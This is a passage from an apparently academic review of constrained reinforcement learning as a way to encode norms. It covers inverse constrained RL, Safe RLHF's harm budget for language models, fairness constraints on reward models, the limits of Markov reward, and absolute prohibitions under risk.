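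The thresholds also have little effect on the recommendations, because they only determine which records the policy learns from. The policy imitates what staff did in the safe states and hardly distinguishes between patients. In the version grouped by age, the largest coefficient in the paper's list is 0.004, so a change of one standard deviation in a patient's age shifts the odds of any action by less than half a per cent. Basu and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the identical rewards, which they attribute to rare adverse events and a deliberately simple estimation method.

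Equal coverage also does not guarantee equal outreach, since the system can recommend doing nothing in a safe state. Basu and colleagues suggest withholding recommendations in unsafe states as an optional safeguard. But the risk model rates the patient's situation, not the action, so the safeguard would exclude the patients most likely to come to harm, even if a visit would have helped them.

Health plans would choose the mode, the share and the cap, and clinicians would make the final decision about each patient. An ethics board approved the study and waived patient consent. The paper does not report asking any patients which mode they would prefer, although the invented example shows that the choice could matter a lot to members of a sicker group.

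### Inferring a constraint from behaviour

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) describes a traveller who takes the longer of two routes across a river because there is a lion on the shorter one. A program that observes the traveller can conclude that it should avoid the shorter route, even if its simulator contains no lion. Scobee and Sastry had already turned this reasoning into a calculation for problems with a limited number of states, and Anwar and colleagues extended it to robots that move continuously.

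The calculation assumes that the demonstrator never breaks the constraint $C$ and otherwise tends to choose histories with a high reward. The probability of a permitted history $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau' \text{ permitted by } C} e^{\beta r(\tau')}},$$

where $r(\tau)$ is its total reward and $\beta$ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the best option. Forbidding a history removes its term from the sum and makes all the others more likely. The method looks for the constraint under which the observed behaviour was most likely.

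Suppose a driver has four routes home, $\beta$ is 1, and the driver takes the main road on ten trips out of ten:

| Route | Reward | Likelihood of the ten trips if this route is forbidden, compared with no constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Past a school | 3 | 56,000 times as high |
| Main road | 2 | zero |
| Ring road | 1 | 2.6 times as high |
| Farm track | −5 | 1.002 times as high |

The evidence for a ban on driving past the school is very strong, because the driver repeatedly gave up reward to avoid it. But forbidding all three unused routes would give the ten observed trips a probability of 1, so likelihood alone always favours banning every action that nobody took. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a term that favours constraints that forbid less.

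A robot has too many possible histories to list, so a neural network estimates whether each action is permitted in each state. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The algorithm finds a policy that earns a high reward under the current constraint, using the Lagrangian method.
2. It compares this policy's behaviour with the demonstrations. The network lowers its estimate for actions that only the policy takes and raises it for actions that only the demonstrator takes.

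In one experiment, an agent was meant to travel round a track but could collect more reward by stepping back and forth on a single square. With the learned constraint, it went round the track as the demonstrator did. Demonstrations can close a loophole that no designer described if the demonstrators don't use it themselves.

Anwar and colleagues also taught a four-legged robot to stay out of a forbidden area, then reused the learned constraint for a robot of a different shape and for one with two disabled legs. Both new robots performed as well as robots that knew the true constraint. The constraints from two simpler methods forbade so much that the new robots earned less reward than robots trained with no constraint.

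### What demonstrations leave open

The main weakness is that the learned constraint is likely to omit a norm that the demonstrators were never tempted to break. In the example, even after a thousand trips, a ban on the farm track would make the driver's behaviour only 1.25 times as likely, because the low reward already explains why nobody goes there. If a new delivery contract made the track profitable, the learned constraint would not forbid using it.

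Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem ill-posed because different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well. An algorithm can select one by choosing the smallest, but that choice is not evidence of what the demonstrator had in mind. Such demonstrations cannot even distinguish a ban from a penalty. Suppose a short cut earns 10, a detour earns 9, and the driver always takes the detour. The driver may regard the short cut as forbidden, or may attach a penalty of 1.5 to it, which lowers its value to 8.5. If roadworks reduce the value of the detour to 8, a driver who regards the short cut as forbidden still takes the detour, while a driver who applies the penalty takes the short cut.

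Demonstrations also leave unclear where danger begins. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. A careful driver never gets closer than that to a stationary obstacle at that speed, so a learner infers a ban on all shorter distances, not just on collisions. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that this holds in general. The best policies are the same whether the constraint bans only failure or every state from which failure is inevitable, so the two can't be told apart from demonstrations. The inferred constraint therefore depends on the demonstrator's vehicle. A lorry that brakes half as hard needs 80 metres to stop from the same speed, but the car's constraint would let it get within 50 metres of the obstacle. Anwar and colleagues' constraint did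 transfer between robots, but it was a fixed line on the ground, so stopping distances probably mattered little.

Recent methods need less data and expose fewer people to danger, but they still rely on the demonstrator being right. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) note in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* that earlier methods often had to try unsafe behaviour and offered few guarantees of finding the true constraint. Their method first learns from the demonstrations how the system moves. It then generates variations on the demonstrated behaviour that would earn more reward, and treats them as examples of what the constraint forbids. In simulated robots, it recovered constraints better than earlier methods that learn from stored data, without using any unsafe examples. But if the demonstrator overlooked a better option, the method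 could wrongly treat that option as forbidden.

A learned constraint is hard to check against real driving data. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses recordings from German motorways to build a test in which cars must stay at least 20 metres apart. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the test's designers chose its "true" constraints arbitrarily, and that even an agent trained on them cannot avoid violations. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) instead infers the distance from the recordings. At 40 metres per second, three methods gave gaps of 125 to 180 metres, at least six times the benchmark's figure. These gaps may reflect the distance people prefer on an open road more than the minimum they would accept.

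*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) tries to separate rules that all drivers share from individual preferences by grouping drivers with similar styles. This could keep one driver's habits out of the learned constraint, but not a prejudice that everyone shares. Suppose loan officers all turn away good applicants from one district because they dislike its residents. The officers lose profit, which the method treats as evidence of a constraint, so it would infer that lending there is forbidden.

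No published study appears to have tested inverse constrained reinforcement learning on biased demonstrators. Work on prediction suggests that human bias does not always carry over to the algorithm. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows that an algorithm can favour the group that the human decision makers were biased against. For example, if officers lend only to the very best applicants from the district, those borrowers repay unusually well, and an algorithm trained on repayments overrates the district. That reversal requires data on outcomes. A method that learns only from the officers' conduct has no such data to correct their prejudice, and the applicants have no influence on the constraint it learns.

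### Learning a cost from verdicts

People can often recognise unsafe behaviour in a task they could not demonstrate themselves. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) train a system in rounds and show an evaluator some of its behaviour after each round. The evaluator labels a stretch of behaviour unsafe if any moment in it is unsafe, but does not have to identify the moment.

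The algorithm gives every state in a stretch the same label. It then classifies a state as unsafe if it occurs more often in unsafe stretches than in safe ones. A harmless junction that a car passes on six unsafe trips and four safe ones therefore counts as unsafe. A truly unsafe state never occurs in a safe stretch, so if the evaluator makes no mistakes and has seen every state, the learned cost can be too high but not too low. A policy that meets the budget under the learned cost then also meets it under the true cost. Gao and colleagues found the opposite bias in estimates of future cost, which made risky actions look safe.

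To save the evaluator's time, the algorithm shows them only behaviour that includes enough new states. In seven of 11 simulated tasks, it earned at least about 80 per cent of the reward earned by the best run of an algorithm given the true cost. In three motorway scenarios, it was about as safe as that algorithm. But in the driving experiments, the evaluator had to judge each state separately, because the untrained car drove so badly that any longer stretch would have been unsafe.

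In these experiments, a script that knew the true cost gave the verdicts rather than people, so the experiments did not test what happens when evaluators are careless or disagree. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that safety often involves subjective judgements and recommend tests with human evaluators. They also assume that the designer already knows the budget, so the evaluator decides what counts as a violation but not how many to allow.

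### Safe RLHF: a budget for harm in language models

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A single score for both helpfulness and harm fixes how much one counts against the other. In 2023 Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which scores them separately.

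It adds a cost model for harm. As *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains, annotators also judge which of two answers is more harmful, and the chance that they pick $y_1$ as the more harmful rises with the difference in cost, $c(y_1) - c(y_2)$. Adding 5 to every cost would leave these comparisons unchanged, so comparisons alone can't set the boundary between safe and harmful answers. The annotators therefore also label single answers as safe or harmful, as *ProSocialAlign* (2025) describes.

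Training then solves a single-step CMDP in which the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) defines the objective as maximising the expected helpfulness score while keeping the expected harm score within a threshold that the developer chooses. Safe RLHF uses the Lagrangian method and adds a term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

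*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) compares Safe RLHF with three other methods, including its own, PbCRL. The percentages show how often each trained model's answers beat those of the model it started from:

| Method | More helpful | Less harmful | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, helpfulness only | 72.5% | 60.7% | −0.57 |
| Chirra and colleagues' method | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.10 |
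| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | −2.97 |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% | −3.03 |

Safe RLHF did better than PPO on both counts, so the constraint did not make the model less helpful. But this was a fairly easy test, because training for helpfulness alone also made answers less harmful, which suggests that the two goals seldom conflicted in these data.

Like any limit on expected cost, this one lets many harmless answers offset a very harmful one. Several successors address this. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. Other work tries to reduce the resources that training takes, because Safe RLHF needs a reward model and a cost model as well as the language model. SafeDPO (2025) solves the problem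 with supervised learning. The method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment* leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes its answer.

These methods mostly extend Safe RLHF rather than replace it. In August 2026, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* still used the original Safe RLHF objective as its standard test, with a reward model and a cost model that other researchers had published. Anyone who reuses a cost model this way can choose a new threshold but keeps the original annotators' view of what is harmful, and users of the finished model choose neither the threshold nor that view.

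### Fairness limits on the reward model

The people who compare answers may also favour some groups over others, and a reward model can learn their bias. Fairness Aware Reward Optimization (FARO) adds fairness constraints to the training of the reward model itself. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, assign each comparison to a group, which can describe either the user or the people mentioned in the prompt. For each group $i$ they calculate $q_i$, the average probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred. Training minimises the usual prediction error subject to

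$$|q_1 - q_i| \le \gamma_i \quad\text{for every other group } i,$$

where group 1 serves as a reference and $\gamma_i$ is a tolerance. With ten groups this takes nine comparisons instead of 45, but two groups on either side of the reference can differ by twice the tolerance.

Choi and colleagues call this demographic parity. Here it means that the reward model predicts preferences equally well for each group, not that each group gets favourable answers equally often. If the averages are 0.75 for men and 0.60 for women, the model can meet the constraint by predicting men's preferences less well, which is another form of levelling down. The penalty on prediction error makes this less likely but does not rule it out. FARO can also impose two other constraints, including equalised odds, a stricter version of equal opportunity.

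Choi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the reward model exceeds its tolerances by no more than a margin that shrinks with more training and more data. Halving the part of this margin that depends on data takes about four times as many comparisons from the smallest group. They also prove that a language model trained on the fair reward is at most slightly less fair than one trained on an ordinary reward, though both could be very unfair. A separate bound limits how much unfairness training can add to the original model, but this limit grows with the distance between the original and trained models. At a distance of 0.5 in the measure they use, the bound allows the gap between groups to grow by 1, the largest gap possible between two probabilities.

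On US census data about employment, where the task was ordinary prediction, FARO reduced the parity gap from 0.037 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. For language models, Choi and colleagues trained the reward on PRISM, a set of human preferences grouped by the participants' backgrounds. They tested it on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. These are the results with the parity constraint on ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that nobody can tell:

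| Model | Bias score, original | Bias score, FARO | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, FARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 59.0% | 59.2% |

In another test, the reward model picked one of ten answers to each prompt that mentioned a demographic group. With the equalised odds constraint, the chosen answers were 81 per cent less toxic than ordinary ones for Gemma, but the reduction was below 10 per cent for the other two models.

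The BBQ comparison is with the original language models, not with a reward model trained on the same preferences without the constraint, so some of the improvement may come from the PRISM data. These tests also used the reward model to choose between finished answers, so they do not directly test the theorem about language models trained on a fair reward.

The developer chooses the groups, the measure and the tolerances. Choi and colleagues suggest stricter tolerances for vulnerable groups, which the method allows. The PRISM participants supplied the preferences but did not choose how large a gap between groups to accept.

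### Asking people to set the threshold

Two studies asked people without AI expertise to make these choices. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 participants chose fairness measures and thresholds for groups, subgroups and individuals. No two set the same thresholds for all three, and they did not agree on a measure. Only two insisted on a gap of zero between groups or subgroups. Participants tended to accept larger gaps between subgroups than between whole groups, although a policy's unfairness to subgroups can be the easiest to miss.

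In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 participants judged a credit-rating system and could say which groups to protect, which fairness measure to use and how much unfairness to accept. Their thresholds for unfairness were mostly strict but varied widely. Some participants wanted the system to satisfy two measures at once, and others to combine parts of different measures into a new one.

Ordinary people can therefore set a threshold, but a constraint needs a single number for everyone. If five people would accept gaps of 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20 percentage points, the median is 5 and the strictest is 0, so whoever picks the rule for combining them has a large influence on the result. Both studies asked about fairness in a system's present outcomes. Participants might choose differently if they knew that a narrower gap in approvals today can widen the gap in credit scores later, as Liu, Dean and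 colleagues showed for lending. Neither study appears to have trained a reinforcement learning system on its participants' thresholds, so there is no evidence yet on whether people would still accept their own limits after seeing the resulting policies.

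## Which norms can be written as constraints

The participants in those two studies could name a threshold, but a threshold needs a quantity to apply to. In a constrained MDP, the quantity is an expected sum of costs, and the cost of each step depends only on the present state and action. The cases so far fit this form to very different degrees:

| Norm | Written form | Memory needed | Guarantee | What was lost |
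|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal loan rates for two groups | Limit on an expected total | None | Holds on average, if the transition probabilities are known | Loans in one group, with no gain for the other |
| Equal approval rates when applications come in waves | Penalty on the gap between two ratios | None for expected totals | None | A firm limit on the gap |
| Equal shares of incidents found at every site | Penalty on a rise in disparity | Running totals, which the policy did not observe | None | The Lyapunov guarantee |
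| Equal shares of goods over time | Fairness score for each history | A counter for each person | Learning finds the best policy in small problems | A small state space |
| A limited gap in acceptance rates at the end of a run | Hard limit with overrides | Counts of past decisions | Holds in every run | Accuracy, and decisions based only on the applicant's own file |
| Housing advertisements that match the eligible audience | Reward for correcting an imbalance | Which groups are behind | None from the algorithm, but an outside firm checks the results | About a tenth of the people reached |
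| Bans with exceptions and duties after a violation | A penalty for each norm | The state of one automaton per norm | None in the larger game | Strict priority for the norms |
| No use of an exception that the agent created | Strict ranking of several values | Whether the agent caused the exception | Tested only on tiny maps | Some uses of exceptions that may be legitimate |
| Harmless answers from a language model | Limit on expected harm | None | None for any single answer | Protection against rare, severe harm |

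### What a single reward cannot express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask which tasks a designer can set with a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions. The states can stand for an office's alternating morning and afternoon sessions, and the actions for serving queue A or queue B first. The norm is that each queue should go first in exactly one of the two sessions.

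Two of the four fixed policies comply with the norm. One puts A first in the morning and B first in the afternoon, and the other does the reverse. Suppose some reward makes both of them optimal, with a total of $v$ each. Together, these two policies put each queue first once in the morning and once in the afternoon. So do the two unfair policies, "always A" and "always B", so their totals also add up to $2v$. Neither total can exceed the optimum $v$, so both equal $v$. Any reward that makes both fair policies optimal therefore makes the unfair ones optimal too.

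Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all conditions, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. If the environment is known, an efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward or show that none exists.

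The theorem limits norms less than it may seem to. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, point out that for any one fixed, non-random policy, some reward makes it optimal. The office could reward "A in the morning, B in the afternoon". The theorem matters if the norm should leave open which queue goes first in the morning, or if the reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly, which is important because training seldom reaches the optimum. Memory also removes the problem, because if the state includes which queue went first this morning, a penalty for putting the same queue first in the afternoon expresses the norm exactly.

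### What limits add

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solves the same two-state example with two limits on expected totals, as in a CMDP. Count 1 for every session in which B goes first, use a discount factor of 0.9, and require a total between 2 and 8:

| Policy | Discounted total | Within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | no |
| A in the morning, B in the afternoon | 4.74 | yes |
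| B in the morning, A in the afternoon | 5.26 | yes |
| Always B | 10 | no |

Constraints can express something that no single reward can. Miura proves that such constraints can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies exactly when no unacceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as a random mixture of acceptable ones. If all the policies are deterministic, it is enough that no acceptable policy shares its occupancy measure with an unacceptable one.

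Miura's limits sort the four policies in the table correctly, but they do not express the norm, because they also allow randomised policies that violate it. An office that tosses a coin before every session puts the same queue first all day on half of all days, yet its expected total is 5, well within the limits. Choosing different costs would not help, because this office has the same occupancy measure as one that tosses a coin once, on the first day, and then follows one of the two fair policies for ever. This matters in practice because the best policy in a CMDP often has to randomise. If the state included the morning's choice, a budget of zero repeats would exclude the office that tosses a coin before every session.

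### Rankings, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate study three kinds of task, and for each they ask whether one reward can rank all policies correctly.

It has been proved that a single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking is a fixed weighted sum of them. "Maximise profit once the norm reaches its threshold" is not such a sum, because a fixed weight would value compliance equally above and below the threshold. Under this rule, no amount of profit makes up for a worse breach below the threshold, and better compliance has no value above it. Except in trivial cases, a strict order of priority and a rule that favours the worst-off can't be written as a single reward either, for similar reasons. This does not contradict the Lagrangian method, which also maximises a weighted sum but only needs weights that lead to a good policy, not weights that rank all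 the others.

Skalse and Abate next consider attitudes to risk. A designer may think that ten wrongful refusals in one run are more than ten times as bad as one. They prove that, if the discount factor is at least 0.5, two rewards that put all conceivable histories in the same order can differ only by a scale and a constant. So adjusting an ordinary reward cannot make a large total count for more than the sum of its parts, but adding a counter to the state can. If the penalty is 1 for the first refusal, 3 for the second, 5 for the third and so on, then without discounting the total penalty for $n$ refusals is $n^2$, or 100 for ten refusals.

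The third kind of task, which Skalse and Abate call modal, concerns what could happen, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". A comparable norm for a bank would be that a refused applicant must still have some way to qualify later. In a known environment, the designer can write such a norm as a state constraint by listing the states with no way back and forbidding them. But Skalse and Abate prove that no reward expresses such a task in every environment. If the rules for qualifying change, the list is wrong. A record of the past does not fix this, because the missing information is the transition probabilities.

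Other formal languages also have gaps. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying a goal and argues that none is both highly expressive and easy to optimise. Temporal logic can express requirements on endless sequences, such as "every complaint eventually gets an answer". According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), reward machines, which are finite automata that output rewards, cannot. But Subramani and colleagues prove that reward machines can express some tasks that temporal logic cannot. A temporal logic formula is either true or false of a whole history, so a policy that is certain to break a rule once gets the same score as one that is certain to break it every day.

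One approach is to specify the task and the norms in different languages. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a home care robot whose reward depends on how quickly it finishes its tasks, while a separate logic expresses its obligations to the person in its care.

### Obstacles that a larger state removes, and some that it does not

Additive limits, such as "at most one wrongful refusal a month on average", can be written directly as constraints. Limits on probability are nearly as easy, because the probability of an event is the expected value of a number that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) uses this to limit the chance that a robot is in a certain position at a certain time step, which requires the state to include a clock. To limit the chance that something ever happens, the state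 needs a flag that records whether it has already happened, so that only the first occurrence counts. A policy that overheats for ten steps in one run out of ten has an expected cost of 1 without the flag and 0.1 with it. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) similarly turns a requirement on the probability of reaching a goal while avoiding danger into a constrained MDP.

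A norm about past events can be written as a condition on the current state if the state includes counters that track those events, but adding them enlarges the state space. Nashed and colleagues note that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts the state includes. They also warn that if the state omits a morally relevant fact, the policy cannot distinguish situations that differ only in that fact, even if a person would judge them differently.

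If a norm compares the ratios between groups that occur in each run, adding counters to the state turns it into a condition on the state, as in the fairness shields. A larger state does not help to write the norm as a constraint if it compares ratios of expected totals, because a random choice between two compliant policies can still violate it.

A norm with an exception can be written as a constraint if the state records the facts that trigger the exception. A duty that arises only after a violation can be too, if the state records the violation and the duty has its own cost. Recording more of the past does not capture a strict ranking of duties, but a designer can handle one by solving a series of CMDPs. The first finds the lowest possible expected cost for the most important norm. The second makes that cost a limit and minimises the cost of the next norm. This continues down the ranking,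 and the last CMDP maximises the reward within all the limits. Because the most important norm has absolute priority, a car whose top norm is to avoid crashes will never leave the garage if driving adds any risk of a crash.

### Comparison with what would have happened

Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have had the same chance of each decision if they had belonged to another group and everything that group membership does not influence had stayed the same. It applies to each person individually, unlike demographic parity and equal opportunity, which compare rates between groups.

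*Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extended counterfactual fairness to sequences of decisions. Its example is PowerED, a 12-week trial for patients at risk of harm from opioids. Each week a learning system gave each patient a short automated call, a longer one, or 20 minutes with a counsellor, based partly on how much pain the patient reported. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions despite being more sensitive to pain. A system that never receives a patient's ethnicity could therefore still give Hispanic patients less time with counsellors.

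A cost based on reported pain cannot express counterfactual fairness, because the norm depends on what the patient would have reported as a member of the other group. The designer can instead add that hypothetical report to the state. Suppose that people in group B report 2 points less pain than people in group A with the same underlying condition. A patient from B who reports 4 then has the state (6, 4), where the first number is what the patient would report as a member of A and the second is what they would report as a member of B. A patient from A who reports 6 has the same state, so any policy that uses only this pair treats the two patients alike. Wang and colleagues prove that these enlarged states form an ordinary MDP in which every policy is counterfactually fair, so the designer doesn't need a constraint.

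The proof assumes that the missing reports are known, but in practice someone has to estimate them. Wang and colleagues assume that chance factors add to each measurement. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) needs a weaker assumption, that a person would keep the same rank in the other group. A first report at the 70th percentile in B corresponds to the 70th percentile in A, and later reports are matched in the same way among people with the same history. The paper also proves limits on the unfairness that estimation errors can cause. However, nobody can check the assumption about ranks directly, because no one belongs to both groups.

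The definition also holds past actions fixed. Suppose earlier staff gave patients in B fewer calls with a counsellor, and the patients got worse as a result. The definition then compares each of them with a member of A who had equally few calls, so the method does not correct for the earlier neglect.

### Comparison by merit

Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a norm for choices such as which group of applicants a firm recruits from. The algorithm may choose one action with a higher probability than another only if the first has a higher long-run value. This applies to every decision, even during training, because an algorithm that is unfair while it learns can badly harm the people who apply early.

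The norm is easy to write down if the values are known. For each pair of actions in a state, it requires the better one to be at least as likely as the other. This is a constraint on the occupancy measure and fits into a linear programme. It does not reduce the maximum reward, since there is always an optimal policy that satisfies it. The norm is harder to apply during learning, because the values are not known at the start.

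Jabbari and colleagues show how serious this is with a row of states. In each state, one action moves a step to the right and the other goes back to the beginning. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except perhaps the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1. If the last state gives 0.5, all actions are equally good, and a fair algorithm must choose between them with equal probability. It can't rule this out until it has seen the last state, so it must choose that way at every step until then. With 20 states, it needs 19 moves to the right in a row to get there, which takes about a million steps on average, while an ordinary algorithm could do it in 19.

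In general, the learning time for exact fairness grows exponentially with the number of states, even if slightly unequal probabilities are allowed. Letting the algorithm favour an action that is only slightly worse avoids this exponential growth, but the time then grows exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. Jabbari and colleagues prove that this growth is also unavoidable. Adding past events to the state would not help, because the algorithm lacks information about the future.

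Merit here means value to the decision maker, so a bank following this norm could still refuse people whom a loan would help. The norm also allows a one-sided bias, as Jabbari and colleagues acknowledge. A firm can always pick group A when A is better but toss a coin when B is better.

### Reasons, dispositions and judgement

Some norms concern why someone acts. A loan officer who refuses an applicant because of race acts wrongly, even if the applicant's credit record would have justified the refusal. A cost function defined on states and actions assigns the same cost to this refusal as to one based on the credit record. The designer can add evidence about reasons to the state, such as whether the agent caused the exception it is using, but that evidence is only a proxy for the reason and can be wrong.

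Dispositions are even harder to capture with constraints. Another of Abel and colleagues' examples has a state that the agent never enters, so no reward can distinguish two policies that differ only there. Similarly, an official who would take a bribe but has never been offered one has the same record as an honest colleague, so every total and every budget is also the same. A tester can create the missing situation by offering a bribe, but only if they think of it.

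Norms that use words such as "reasonable" are also hard to write as constraints. A driver must keep a reasonable distance, which depends on the weather, the traffic and much else. The designer can include these facts in the state, but someone still has to decide what distance is reasonable given them. A cost model can be trained on people's verdicts, but this fixes the standard to the judgements in the training data. When a new kind of case arises, a court can revise its view of what is reasonable, whereas the trained model outputs a cost whether or not anyone has thought about such a case.

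### Testing a general translation

Balakrishnan and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to translate fairness principles into CMDPs. Their SCALES framework has three components: a rule for combining several people's rewards into one, constraints calculated from observed histories, and constraints on the causal effect of an attribute such as gender. They use these to express eight principles, including individual and group fairness, equity in proportion to contribution, and priority for the worst-off.

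Some of the translations change the norm's meaning. The translation of the worst-off principle sets the reward at each step to the smallest reward anyone receives at that step. If a baker gives out one doughnut per round among three children, this minimum is zero in every round, so a fair rota has the same total as giving every doughnut to one child. The principle is about the smallest total over time, so the translation needs counters that track what each person has received. Equity compares each person's expected reward divided by their contribution, which works if contributions are fixed. If the policy changes how much people contribute, the norm compares ratios in which both the reward and the contribution depend on the policy.

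The causal constraints are the hardest to fit into the CMDP framework, because a CMDP fixes the cost of each state and action in advance. The effect of gender on a person's benefits depends on how the system would treat that person under each gender, so it can change whenever the policy does. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that CPO, which assumes fixed costs, still worked well in their tests. The difficulty can disappear in a one-step problem. If nothing in the causal model influences gender, the total effect of gender on decisions is the difference between the two groups' approval rates, and the constraint is demographic parity.

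Balakrishnan and colleagues' main test simulates a government that decides who gets subsidised health care. Without a constraint, nearly all men and no women got the subsidy. Under at least three of the five fairness principles tested, nobody got it. A limit on the gap in benefits did better because the government then subsidised women more often than men, though the total reward fell by about 20 per cent. However, the paper's formulas do not fit these results. Under them, a subsidy never adds more to a person's benefit than it costs, so a government that maximised the stated reward would have no reason to subsidise anyone. The test still illustrates how they intend the framework to be used, which is to let a designer see what a principle leads to before adopting it.

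### Absolute prohibitions and risk

Even a norm that can be written exactly needs a limit, and for an absolute prohibition the obvious limit is zero. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described rights as side constraints, which restrict what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing violations. So you may not kill one innocent person to prevent two other killings. A positive budget for total violations does not capture this rule, because it lets a system commit one violation now to avoid two later.

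A limit of zero is workable when the system controls whether it complies. A fairness shield can keep two groups' acceptance rates equal in every run because it makes the final decisions. But a limit of zero on the risk of killing someone would prevent a self-driving car from being driven at all, and if even a parked car carries some risk, no policy satisfies the constraint. Prohibiting only acts that are certain to kill would rule out almost nothing, since hardly any act is certain to kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists absolute constraints among the things that may be hard to fit into the standard theory of rational choice, which is based on maximising expected value.

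A small positive limit on risk lets the car drive, but it also allows any journey below the limit, however trivial its purpose. An algorithm that maximises reward will accept more risk, up to the limit, whenever that increases reward. No amount of reward can justify exceeding the limit, so the constraint is still stricter than a penalty, but it is no longer an absolute prohibition.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise a further problem for such thresholds. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may be doing it on purpose or may be innocent. Suppose shooting is permitted if the chance of innocence is below 5 per cent. Imagine two such skiers on separate slopes, each with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Each shot is permissible on its own. But the chance that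 at least one skier is innocent is $1 - 0.96^2$, or 7.8 per cent, so shooting both seems forbidden.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that constraints protect individual people. Each skier has a claim not to be shot without sufficient certainty, and in each case the certainty is sufficient. Nobody has a claim based on the combined probability, so both shots are permissible.

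A designer must decide whether a limit applies to each person's risk or to the chance that anyone in the group is wronged. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants a month, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of a wrongful refusal, independently of the others. This meets a limit of 0.1 per cent per person, but the chance of at least one wrongful refusal in the month is 63 per cent, far above a limit of 5 per cent on that chance. To meet the 5 per cent limit, the bank would have to reduce each applicant's risk to about 0.005 per cent, and a bank with ten times as many applicants would have to reduce it to a tenth of that. It is hard to see why applicants to a larger bank should be entitled to more protection.

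This favours Aboodi and colleagues' view, but a limit per person does not cap the total. With ten million applicants, the bank could expect to refuse 10,000 people wrongly and still comply. A shared budget caps the total, but each person's protection then depends on when they arrive. If the budget allows a total risk of 5 per cent, the first skier's 4 per cent uses most of it, so the second skier is safe only because the first was shot.
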